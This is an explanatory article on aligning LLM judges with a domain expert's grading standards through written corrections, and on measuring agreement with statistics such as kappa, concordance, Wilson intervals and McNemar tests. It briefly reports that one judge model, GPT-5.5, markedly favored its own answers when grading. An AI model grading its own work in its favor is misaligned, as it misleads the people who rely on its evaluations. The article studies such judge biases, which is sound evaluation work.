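# Aligning LLM judges with a domain expert's standards from a few written corrections, without fine-tuning

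## LLM judges and where they depart from domain experts

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of another model. Developers use them because human grading is slow and expensive. For example, a support lead cannot read the thousands of replies a company's chatbot writes each day, so the company instructs a second model to grade them. In specialised work, the judge's verdicts often differ from those of a domain expert, such as a clinician, a lawyer or the support lead, and a team that trusts the judge then improves its product by the wrong standard.

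The judge's *prompt* is everything it receives, normally the instruction to grade, the input the other model received, the output to grade, and a *rubric*, which is the written criteria and the scale. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, represents the process as $R = J(C_1, \dots, C_n)$, where $J$ is the judge, the $C_i$ are the candidate outputs and $R$ is the result. The judge grades a single output when $n = 1$ and compares a pair when $n = 2$. The verdict is usually pass or fail, a score on a scale such as 1 to 5, or a choice of the better of two outputs.

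There are two ways to change how such a model grades. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further, which changes its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text. *In-context learning* does not change the weights. Instead, rules or worked examples in the prompt guide the model's answers for as long as they remain there.

### Generic standards and an expert's standards

*MemAlign*, a post by the data and AI company Databricks that introduces a method for aligning judges, gives three examples of judges disagreeing with experts. In one, a user asked to delete all files in the home directory, and the judge had to decide whether the request was safe. The judge passed it because the language was appropriate, while the expert saw malicious intent.

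In another example, a customer complained of a frustrating double charge. A support bot replied that a change of payment method had caused it and that one charge would be reversed within five to seven business days. The judge approved the reply because it answered the question, explained the cause and gave a timeline. The expert agreed on the facts but rejected the reply as cold, saying it should have opened with reassurance and closed with an offer of support.

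The last example is a SQL query for revenue by customer segment in one quarter. The judge found the syntax and joins correct, but the expert found that the query read raw tables instead of the company's certified view, counted cancelled orders and ignored currency conversion.

Databricks explains all three cases by saying that the judge applies generic best practice, while the expert applies standards that come from business goals, internal policy and past incidents. In its view, a model is unlikely to have been trained on those standards. This explanation fits the SQL query very well, because nobody outside the company could know which view it had certified. It fits the deletion request less well, because most people with no special training would hesitate over a command to wipe a home directory, and the judge seems to have graded the wording instead of the safety.

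### The size of the gap in expert fields

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of how often an LLM judge agrees with domain experts. The researchers wrote 25 questions in dietetics and 25 in mental health, had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answer each one, and asked ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists which answer was better. GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers. It agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, compared with 50% expected by chance. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%.

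Instructing the judge to act as an expert in the field raised its agreement with the experts by four points in each field, or one question out of 25. On clarity in mental health, the same instruction cut agreement from 70% to 40%. Ten lay people per field, recruited online, agreed with the judge without this instruction 80% of the time. Szymanski and colleagues suspect the judge agrees more with lay people because developers train these models largely on lay people's preferences, but they did not test that explanation. Whatever the cause, a judge can seem well aligned to everyone else on a project while disagreeing with the domain expert.

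The written reasons are more useful than the percentages. Experts objected to advice that could do harm, such as giving someone a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms, and the judge often failed to flag it. Both valued clarity, but the experts took it to mean short, plain and well ordered, while the judge tended to equate it with detail.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger discrepancy on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on public procurement disputes. Three models each wrote a judgment on the exam's case, and the official committee marked them. GPT-4o, given the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, then marked the same three judgments. To pass, candidates need 50 out of 100 points and no cardinal errors.

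| Model that wrote the judgment | Legal provisions, out of 30 (committee / judge) | Language and style, out of 10 (committee / judge) | Total, out of 100 (committee / judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 / 28 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

The judge's scores were close to the committee's on style for the two better texts, but far from them on law. The judge also failed to rank the work. The committee's scores for the best and worst judgments differed by 29 points, while the judge's differed by five. This is a case study of three texts and one judge model, GPT-4o, which is now old. Still, the judge had a detailed rubric and the right answer, which many judges in production lack.

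Newer models have narrowed the gap between LLM judges and experts in some places. The best recent comparison in medicine is *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). In it, 149 practising physicians, each working within their own specialty, compared pairs of answers to 620 real clinical questions. The answers came from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool. The three general models then judged the same pairs.

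The judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best but differed on the order of the rest. Kendall's tau measures the correlation between two rankings, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Gemini averaged 0.467, Claude 0.267 and GPT-5.5 −0.200. GPT-5.5 markedly favored its own answers. Pooling the judges into a jury gave a tau of −0.067.

These figures are coarse because four systems make only six pairs to rank. The judges also ran with minimal reasoning and a one-line question for each quality they rated, so the result describes an unadapted judge. That is the right starting point here, but not an upper limit on how well a judge can do. OpenEvidence, one of the products compared, collected the data and paid the physicians, although none of the researchers is affiliated with it.

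In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge agreed with individual experts more often (68% of their choices between research reports) than two experts agreed with each other (58%), though on only ten pairs of reports.

Some results of this sort overstate the judge's performance. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows that pooling the labels of raters who disagree often makes a judge appear to match or surpass humans. The pooled label smooths out each rater's peculiarities, so it is easier to match than an individual rater's label.

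Even a fair result of this kind doesn't show a support lead whether the judge will match a particular expert. A judge that predicts the typical expert well may still be wrong where this expert differs from others, and it has to reproduce those differences.

### Four causes, and what a written correction can repair

In an invented example, an online shop uses an LLM judge to pass or fail its chatbot's replies. The rubric requires that a reply be accurate, answer the customer's question and state what happens next. A customer writes that a parcel for their daughter's birthday, due on Tuesday, has not come. The chatbot replies that the depot had to relabel the parcel and that it will arrive on Friday. The judge passes the reply, but the support lead fails it and writes, "Reassure the customer first. The explanation comes after."

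The judge disagrees with the expert here because the rubric is missing the expert's rule. The judge applied all three criteria correctly, and even a better model would not have guessed the fourth. A written correction fixes this cause of disagreement more directly than any other, because the correction is the missing rule or nearly so. Databricks argues that a judge may need dozens of contrasting examples to learn a rule that one comment can state outright.

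Evidence that missing content matters comes from law. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of automatic graders for legal answers, reports that a rubric written for the particular task does the most to improve agreement with human graders. On German exams, GPT-5 agreed best with the graders when it had both their marking scheme and a sample solution. The review lists agreement of 0.60 in criminal law and 0.91 in public law, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.31 and 0.58 when GPT-5 had neither. The same additions lowered agreement for GPT-5.1, so more guidance does not always help.

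Missing rules may also explain why LLM judges agree with one another more than with human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran several judges on seven sets of human ratings with graded levels and found this pattern in every set. Models from a higher price tier repeated the errors. The raters may have followed conventions that nobody had written into the criteria, though Rao and Callison-Burch call this explanation exploratory and cannot separate it from others, such as similar training data. If it is right, a stronger judge or a second one will not help much, since neither would have been given those conventions.

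Suppose the shop's rubric does require an empathetic tone. The chatbot ends its message with "Thank you for your patience", which the judge counts as empathy and the support lead does not. *The expert and the judge read the same criterion differently.* The split over clarity in the dietetics and mental-health study was of this kind. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) isolates this kind of disagreement in Thai bar-exam grading. Three examiners and three LLM judges all noticed the same missing citation in a candidate's answer. One examiner placed the answer in a low band, two placed it in a high one, and the judges settled in the middle. The grading regulation did not cover this omission, so each reading was consistent with it.

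A written correction can fix this too, if it specifies what counts (e.g. "a polite closing phrase does not count as reassurance"). But the clarification has to come from the expert. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) used disagreements between judges to find ambiguous clauses, then edited those clauses without human input. This raised the judges' agreement with each other but not their agreement with humans.

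Corrections do less when *the judge lacks the knowledge to see the fault*. If the chatbot promises delivery on Friday and the courier does not serve that island on Fridays, the judge cannot notice the error. The support lead can write the fact down, but this will only help the judge catch that error about that island. The Polish models cited articles of law that do not exist, and a note that one such article is fictitious does not help a judge spot another. Nagl cites work in which judges without a reference answer agreed with experts only on questions that the judges could answer themselves. This problem requires a reference text, a lookup tool or a judge that knows the field. Where none of these is available, the item should go to the expert.

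The remaining possibility is that *the judge is too lenient* and passes a reply that breaks a rule, even though the rule is in the rubric, its meaning is clear, and the judge has the facts. One rubric in *Judging the Judges* (2026) required a clear statement that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. A response argued that overriding the refusal could be justified, and GPT-4o-mini did not treat this as the serious failure it was under the rubric. When GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 disagreed, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.61% of the cases examined.

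Leniency probably contributed to the Polish result as well. The lack of a rule in the judge's eight criteria that a cardinal error means failure cannot explain the scores, because the committee set disqualification aside, marked the texts in full and still gave zero for legal provisions. The study's design cannot show whether GPT-4o was unable to recognise the bad citations or recognised them and marked generously.

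LLM judges are sometimes too lenient, but in most of the comparisons by Rao and Callison-Burch they were harsher than the human raters. Telling a lenient judge to be strict is also risky. Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, graded a computer-vision exam with many models. The best models came closer to the human marks than two human graders came to each other. But adding a short "strict grader" passage to the prompt pushed 14 of 17 open-weights models at least eight marks out of 35 away from the human grades on average, and three of those stopped grading altogether.

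A correction such as "fail any reply that explains before it reassures" is much better than "you are too generous" because it ties severity to a fault the judge can look for. If a judge consistently scores half a point too high, numerical calibration helps more than written corrections. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), two models that tracked human essay scores equally well differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays, and 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to remove most of the error that calibration could remove.

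## Measuring agreement between the judge and the expert on a small sample

After giving its judge the support lead's corrections, a team needs to check whether the judge now grades more like the support lead. The test requires labelled replies that played no part in the alignment, because the prompt already contains the right answers for the replies the corrections were about.

The team draws a random sample of replies for the expert to label and sets part of it aside as a *held-out set*, which it uses only for testing. It runs the unaligned judge on the held-out replies and compares the verdicts with the expert's labels. It then aligns the judge, using only corrections on the other replies, and repeats the comparison with the aligned judge on the same held-out replies.

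The expert should label the replies before seeing the judge's verdicts, because a verdict with a plausible reason may sway them. The sample should also be random. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reports that researchers commonly collect expert ratings on whatever items are convenient, without justifying the sample size.

Both runs should use the same version of the judge's model, so that the effect of a model change isn't mistaken for the effect of alignment. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) gives an example from MagicSchool, whose AI products millions of teachers use. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one of MagicSchool's judges, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the products had not become less accurate.

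Suppose the online shop's support lead labels 40 held-out replies, passing 24 and failing 16, and the judge grades them before and after alignment.

| | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 23 | 22 |
| Only the judge passes | 11 | 4 |
| Only the expert passes | 1 | 2 |
| Both fail | 5 | 12 |
| Exact agreement | 70% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.30 | 0.68 |

### Four measures of agreement

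*Exact agreement* is the share of items on which the judge and the expert give the same verdict. If $j_i$ is the judge's verdict on item $i$, $e_i$ is the expert's and $n$ is the number of items, then

$$p_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[j_i = e_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The unaligned judge matches the support lead on 28 of 40 replies and the aligned judge on 34. The weakness of this measure is that it ignores luck. A judge that passed every reply would reach 60% here.

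*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if the judge and the expert assigned passes and fails at random, each at their own pass rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Before alignment, the judge passes 85% of replies and the support lead passes 60%, so $p_e = 0.85 \times 0.60 + 0.15 \times 0.40 = 0.57$ and $\kappa = 0.13/0.43 \approx 0.30$. After alignment, the judge passes 65%, so $p_e = 0.53$ and $\kappa = 0.32/0.47 \approx 0.68$.

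Neither measure shows which way the errors go, so it's worth also reporting how many bad replies the judge caught and how many good ones it passed. Before alignment, 11 of the judge's 12 errors were replies it passed and the support lead failed. The whole improvement came from catching more bad replies. The judge caught 5 of the 16 before alignment and 12 afterwards, while the number of good replies it passed fell from 23 of 24 to 22.

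Kappa is hard to interpret when nearly every item has the same label. If the judge and the expert each fail one of 40 replies, but not the same one, they agree on 95% of the replies, but kappa is −0.03. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of automatically extracting legal reasoning, reports a kappa of −0.11 for one quality. The ratings for that quality matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point.

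Some researchers drop kappa for this reason. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it because its validation sets are deliberately skewed, and uses alternatives including PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa. For pass-or-fail verdicts, PABAK is $2p_o - 1$. As *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) points out, it depends only on the observed agreement, which makes it stable but means it adds nothing to exact agreement. If the expert fails two replies of 40 and the judge passes all of them, PABAK is 0.90 and kappa is 0. Kappa is the better guide here because the judge missed both failures.

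When verdicts are scores, the distance between them matters too. *Mean absolute error* is the average distance:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |j_i - e_i|$$

Mean absolute error is easy to explain because it uses the units of the scale. RAND, a research organisation, reports normalised errors of 9 to 25 percentage points for its LLM graders. But mean absolute error does not distinguish a judge that is always a point too generous from one that is sometimes a point too generous and sometimes a point too harsh.

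The *concordance correlation coefficient* measures how closely the two sets of scores match, with 1 for identical scores:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2 s_{je}}{s_j^2 + s_e^2 + (\bar{j} - \bar{e})^2}$$

In this formula, $s_{je}$ is the covariance of the two sets of scores, $s_j^2$ and $s_e^2$ are their variances, and $\bar{j}$ and $\bar{e}$ are their means. The last term of the denominator penalises a constant offset between judge and expert, which an ordinary correlation ignores.

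The choice of measure matters a lot. For example, an expert might score four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, while Judge A gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5 and Judge B gives every reply a 3.

| | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa | Mean absolute error | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0% | −0.23 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Judge B | 25% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Judge A is far more useful, since subtracting a point from each of its scores would make them match the expert's, while Judge B doesn't distinguish the replies at all. Only the concordance coefficient reflects this difference. But it combines three faults (poor ranking, a constant offset and the wrong spread), so a low value doesn't show which one to fix. It also rises when the sample covers a wider range of quality, even if the judge's errors stay the same size, so values from different samples aren't directly comparable.

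Quadratic-weighted kappa extends kappa to scores by penalising each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses it to validate its judge. For numerical scores, weighted kappa equals the concordance coefficient if the variances and covariance are calculated by dividing by $n$, so there is no need to report both.

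### How much 40 replies can establish

The 40 replies are a sample, and another 40 would give a different percentage. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the judge's true agreement rate:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed agreement, and $z = 1.96$ gives a 95% interval. The Wilson interval is about 71% to 93% for 34 matches out of 40, and about 55% to 82% for 28 out of 40. The simpler textbook interval, $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, is unreliable when agreement is near 0% or 100%. For 40 matches out of 40, it runs from 100% to 100%, whereas the Wilson interval starts at 91%.

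These two intervals overlap, but the right way to compare the two versions of the judge is with a *paired* test, because both graded the same replies. The McNemar test is a paired test that uses only the replies where one version was right and the other wrong, since replies that both got right or both got wrong contain no evidence about which version is better.

Suppose alignment fixed 8 of the 12 errors and introduced 2 new ones, which leaves 6. If alignment made no real difference, each of these 10 changes would be as likely to be a new error as a fix. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2, in either direction, is

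$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{10}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{112}{1024} \approx 0.11$$

The usual threshold is 0.05, so a gain of 15 percentage points on 40 replies is not established at the 5% level.

This is the exact version of the test. With many changed items, researchers use a chi-squared approximation instead. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* switches to the binomial calculation when there are fewer than 20. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found the exact version too conservative and recommends the *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. That brings the shop's p-value to about 0.065, still above the threshold.

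A real improvement is still the most likely explanation, but the sample is too small to rule out luck. If the same rates held on 60 replies, with 12 fixes and 3 new errors, the exact test would give a p-value of about 0.035. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition a team measures. The shop has more than that and still can't rule out luck, so 30 is better read as a minimum for estimating agreement than as enough to confirm a modest gain.

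### Making a few labels go further, and keeping the test clean

A team with only 20 replies corrected by the expert can't easily set half of them aside for testing. *K-fold cross-validation* lets the team use every reply for both alignment and testing. The team splits the 20 replies into, say, five groups of four. It aligns a judge on four of the groups and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this with a new judge until each group has been left out once. Every reply then has a verdict from a judge that never received its correction, and the team computes agreement over all 20. Databricks used cross-validation when it tested MemAlign on Genie Code, one of its own products.

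The team has to repeat the whole alignment for each fold of the cross-validation. If it writes rules from all 20 corrections and only then splits the replies, every test reply has already influenced the rules. Even when done correctly, cross-validation measures the alignment method rather than the judge the team will deploy, because it tests five slightly different judges and the team will deploy a sixth, aligned on all 20 corrections. The five judges also share most of their corrections, so the results are less independent than 20 separate tests would be.

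The *bootstrap* gives an interval for any measure, including those with no convenient formula. A computer draws 40 replies at random from the 40 held-out ones, putting each back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It computes kappa on this sample, then repeats the process many times. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of LLMs diagnosing errors in maths tutoring, used 1,000 repeats. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the aligned judge's kappa of 0.68, a standard large-sample formula gives roughly 0.45 to 0.91, and a bootstrap should give a similar interval.

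To compare two judges, the computer scores both on each resample and records the difference. But the bootstrap only reuses cases already in the sample. If the judge and the expert agree on all 40 replies, they also agree on every resample, and the interval shrinks to a single point.

The larger danger is *leakage*, where information about the test items gets into the alignment, usually through near-duplicates. For example, a chatbot writes almost the same message to many customers whose parcels are late. If the support lead has corrected one of these messages and another is in the held-out set, a judge that looks up similar past cases can copy the verdict. Its score will then overstate how well it judges new kinds of replies. The remedy is to group replies by template, conversation or customer before splitting, and to keep each group on one side of the split. Splitting by date also helps,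 because the team will use the judge on replies written after the corrections.

A developer can also cause leakage by reading the held-out errors, adding a rule to fix them and testing again on the same replies, which turns the held-out set into alignment data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* advises tuning the judge on separate data and validating any improved version on a set other than the study's own.

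### The expert's own consistency

Experts don't always agree with themselves. A support lead who grades the same reply twice, two months apart, may pass it once and fail it once, and no judge can match both labels.

An expert's inconsistency limits the score a judge can reach, but a judge can still agree with the expert more often than the expert does with themselves. Suppose the support lead has a stable standard but departs from it at random on 10% of replies. Two rounds of the lead's labels will then agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of replies. A judge that applied the standard perfectly would match either round 90% of the time, because only the lead makes slips. For the same reason, a judge can agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other. This may partly explain how GPT-5.5 did so in *The Alien Space of Science*.

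To estimate the limit on agreement, the team can ask the expert to relabel some of the held-out replies a few weeks later, in a new order and without seeing the old labels. The estimate will be rough. If 18 of 20 labels match, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 70% to 97%.

Most published studies compare the judge's agreement with humans to the agreement between different people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge matched human labels of rubric violations 86.7% of the time, against 88.9% between pairs of humans. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found 62–80% agreement between judge and humans and 69–77% among the humans. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) reports a kappa of only about 0.4 for both comparisons on 30 shared items, and attributes most of the error to ambiguous cases near the boundary between labels.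 A judge with a kappa of 0.4 can thus be about as good as another human rater, but it can also be poor if the humans agree closely with each other. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the scores of nine annotators had an average correlation of 0.967, so human inconsistency could not explain much of any disagreement with the judge.

When a judge is meant to reproduce only the support lead's decisions, the lead's disagreement with themselves is noise, but their disagreement with colleagues may reflect exactly the standard the judge has to learn. Disagreement between experts becomes a problem when several of them correct the same judge and their rules conflict.

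### The alternative annotator test

Even with these figures, a team still has to decide whether the judge is good enough to use. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose testing whether the judge represents a group of human annotators as well as one of its members does. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

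1. Leave out one annotator, $h_j$. For each item, compute the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as $h_j$.
2. Count the items on which the judge's share is at least as high as that of $h_j$. The proportion of such items is $\rho_j^f$. The proportion on which the share of $h_j$ is at least as high as the judge's is $\rho_j^h$. Ties count towards both.
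3. Test whether $\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$, using a paired t-test. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the judge is than a human. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, and apply a correction for running several tests at once (the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure).
5. Compute the winning rate $\omega$, the share of annotators against whom the judge passed. If $\omega \geq 0.5$, the judge can replace a human annotator.

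Suppose three support leads and the judge label 60 replies. When the first lead and the judge are each compared with the other two leads, the first lead is closer on 10 replies, the judge is closer on 7, and they tie on 43. Counting ties for both gives $\rho_j^f = 50/60 \approx 0.83$ for the judge and $\rho_j^h = 53/60 \approx 0.88$ for the lead. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the t-test gives $p \approx 0.017$, and the judge passes against all three leads if the results for the other two are similar. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the p-value is about 0.24 and the judge fails.

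So the verdict can depend heavily on $\varepsilon$, which the team chooses for itself. Calderon and colleagues also found that nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when $\varepsilon$ was above 0.3, and that nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. Their value for experts is generous. It lets the number of items where the judge does worse than the expert exceed the number where it does better by up to a fifth of all items. They justify this by the higher cost of experts, but errors in expert fields are often more serious too, and a clinic would have good reason to choose a lower value.

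Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results also varied between criteria within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour but struggled with shape. When experts had rated emotional support for queer teenagers on ten qualities, every model passed on sensitivity and failed on the same four others. A team should therefore test each criterion separately. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt helped nearly every judge, and on a summarisation dataset it raised GPT-4o-mini's average winning rate from 0 to 0.77.

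When 89% of items have the same score, a judge that always gives that score passes the basic test because it ties with the humans so often. Calderon and colleagues correct this by giving more weight to items with rarer labels.

The test also has a version for a single expert, which suits the shop better. The support lead's labels become the reference, ordinary support agents label the same replies, and the test compares how often the judge and each agent match the lead. The team can use the result to decide whether the judge or the agents should do the rest of the grading. Choosing weak agents can make the test too easy for the judge, so the team should report who the agents were.

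*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the test, drops the requirement that the same people label every item. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and uses a bootstrap to check that disagreement within the panel rises by no more than 10%. In simulations with 100 items, it accepted better-than-human judges 88% of the time and worse-than-human judges less than 5% of the time. On real data, 18 models passed in 35% of model-dataset pairs, or 47% when each used its best prompt. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

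A judge does better on both group tests when it matches what the annotators have in common. In one simulation by Omar and colleagues, a judge that followed a minority of the annotators rarely passed when the majority dominated the pool. A judge that correctly learned one support lead's unusual standards could fail in the same way, which is another reason to use the single-expert version.

### When failures are rare

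The shop's held-out set contains 16 bad replies out of 40, but a working chatbot fails far less often, so a larger share of the judge's flags will be wrong in use. Rohlfs and colleagues ran MagicSchool's 21 judges, each checking for one kind of failure, such as factual errors or excessive praise, on 2,482 synthetic test cases. The judges raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 (0.6%) were correct.

The same judges had high overall agreement. They made 21 × 2,482 = 52,122 verdicts, of which 3,978 were false flags. If all the unflagged verdicts were right, agreement was about 92%. The improved judges later confirmed 43 failures, so the original judges had missed at least 19, but that hardly changes the percentage. Under the same assumption, kappa is about 0.01, which describes the judges much better.

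If 10 replies in 10,000 are bad, and a judge catches all 10 but also flags 1% of the good ones, about 100 of its roughly 110 flags are false. It still agrees with the expert 99% of the time.

The shop's aligned judge would have the same problem. On the held-out set, 12 of the 14 replies it failed were actually bad. It caught 75% of the bad replies and wrongly failed 2 of the 24 good ones, or about 8%. At those rates, if only 2% of the chatbot's replies were bad, the judge would catch 15 of the 20 bad replies in every 1,000 and wrongly fail about 82 good ones. Only about one in six of the replies it failed would actually be bad.

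MagicSchool reduced its false flags in three ways. It ran some judges up to five times on each case and flagged a case only if it failed every run. It also chose the best model for each judge and rewrote most of the rubrics so that only clear or pervasive failures counted. The number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, of which 43 were correct. Rohlfs and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the rubrics, though they did not test the three changes separately. They also chose the new settings and measured the improvement on the same 2,482 cases, so the improvement on new cases may be smaller.

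False flags are easy to measure, since the expert only has to label a sample of the replies the judge flagged. Missed failures are much harder. If the expert checks 30 randomly chosen replies that the judge passed and finds nothing wrong, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of bad replies among all those the judge passed still extends to 11%.

MagicSchool dealt with this by building a separate set of 570 severe failures, with 12 to 79 for each judge. The final judges caught all of them, but for the judge with 12 cases, the exact 95% confidence interval for the catch rate extends down to 73.5%. The set was also easier than real traffic, because the team kept only cases that both human reviewers and several LLM judges had recognised as failures.

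## Collecting written corrections from the expert

After setting aside the held-out set, the team can start collecting corrections to align the judge. The expert has little time, so the team has to choose carefully which replies to ask about and what to ask for.

### The feedback record

A *feedback record* holds one graded item together with what the judge and the expert made of it. For the late birthday parcel, it would look like this:

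| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Input | The customer's parcel for their daughter's birthday, due on Tuesday, has not come |
| Output | The depot had to relabel the parcel, and it will arrive on Friday |
| Judge's verdict | Pass: accurate, answers the question, states what happens next |
| Expert's label | Fail |
| Written correction | "Reassure the customer first. The explanation comes after." |
| Source | The support lead, with the date |

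Databricks offers MemAlign in MLflow, an open-source software package. MLflow's guide *Judge Alignment* describes attaching these fields to a *trace*, the log of one run of the application. The judge's verdict and the expert's label must be on the same trace and carry the judge's name, because alignment compares them. A team with separate judges for tone and accuracy therefore needs a separate label for each. If the team files a complaint about tone under accuracy, the accuracy judge will learn to apply the wrong standard.

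The correction should be in the expert's own words. For *MultEval*, Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people who evaluate LLM systems in teams. One recalled colleagues keeping only the requirements they thought the model could meet, which left out much of the experience behind the requirements. A developer who tidies up the support lead's comment can likewise lose the important part.

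The source field shows whose standard a correction expresses. Databricks' current documentation, *Align LLM judges with human feedback*, advises including several domain experts. That suits a judge meant to represent a group, but not one meant to reproduce a single support lead's decisions.

A useful correction identifies what decided the verdict and what a good reply would have done instead:

| Vague | Useful |
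|---|---|
| "Too cold." | "Reassure the customer before explaining the delay. 'Thank you for your patience' doesn't count." |
| "Not helpful enough." | "It tells the customer to ring the courier. We ring the courier for them." |
| "Inaccurate." | "It promises Friday, but this courier doesn't serve the island on Fridays." |

Vague corrections are much easier to write. Databricks asks for detailed explanations, but one sample correction in its code is "Missing key product features", which doesn't name the features. The comment on the double charge in its MemAlign post is a better model, because the expert specifies how the reply should open and close and suggests an apology.

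An expert with time for only one sentence should write about the specific reply rather than the general principle. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, Hassell, Zhang and colleagues at Megagon Labs (2025) gave models similar past examples with critiques attached. Each critique had a reason specific to the case and a general lesson, and the researchers tried removing one or the other. The general lesson alone was best in only one of 21 combinations of model and dataset. The specific reason alone often did at least as well as both together, although GPT-5, the strongest of the three models, did best with both on four of seven datasets. General lessons may be more useful to a team that plans to turn its corrections into rules.

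### Which replies to show the expert

Labelling a reply takes much less time than explaining the label, so the support lead can first label a batch without seeing the judge's verdicts, then write corrections only for the most instructive replies.

Most of the corrections will address disagreements, since these show where the judge is wrong. The unaligned judge disagreed with the support lead on 12 of the 40 held-out replies, so labelling another 40 should produce about 12 more disagreements to correct.

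But if the set contained only disagreements, the judge could become too harsh, because nearly every correction would be a reason to fail something. In 11 of those 12 cases, the judge passed a reply that the support lead failed. MLflow recommends that at least 30% of the examples be positive and at least 30% negative. Adding four replies that the judge was right to pass would give the shop 16 records, five of them passes, which is just over the minimum. The support lead should explain these too (e.g. "Short, but it reassures first, and the customer only wanted a date").

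Borderline replies help because they show the limits of what the expert accepts. The team can find them by running the judge several times and picking the replies whose verdict changes, or by asking the support lead to mark any reply that was hard to decide. Two similar replies with opposite labels are especially useful because few differences could explain the verdicts. Experts are also least consistent on borderline replies, so it's better to leave a reply out if the support lead can't settle on a label.

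Some evidence suggests that choosing replies deliberately works better than drawing them at random. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that generates automatic checks for an LLM's outputs and keeps those that best match a person's grades. The study compared four ways of choosing 16 outputs to grade. One chose at random, one chose likely bad outputs, one chose likely good outputs, and one alternated between the two kinds. Random choice gave very uneven results over ten trials, and the other methods gave better alignment. Alternating, which EvalGen uses, was not consistently the best of them. The test covered only two datasets, and the three deliberate methods picked the same outputs in every trial, so their results were bound to be steady.

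Replies chosen in this way are only for alignment, and the held-out set still has to be random.

### How many corrections to collect

Databricks advises at least 10 graded traces and says that 50 to 100 give better results. MLflow also sets a minimum of 10 and adds that the right number depends on the alignment method. *LLM-Judge ↔ Human Alignment*, from the documentation for the annotation tool Potato, describes 100 to 200 labels as standard. That figure is for a different procedure, in which the team compares the judge with the labels, edits the rubric by hand and repeats until kappa is high.

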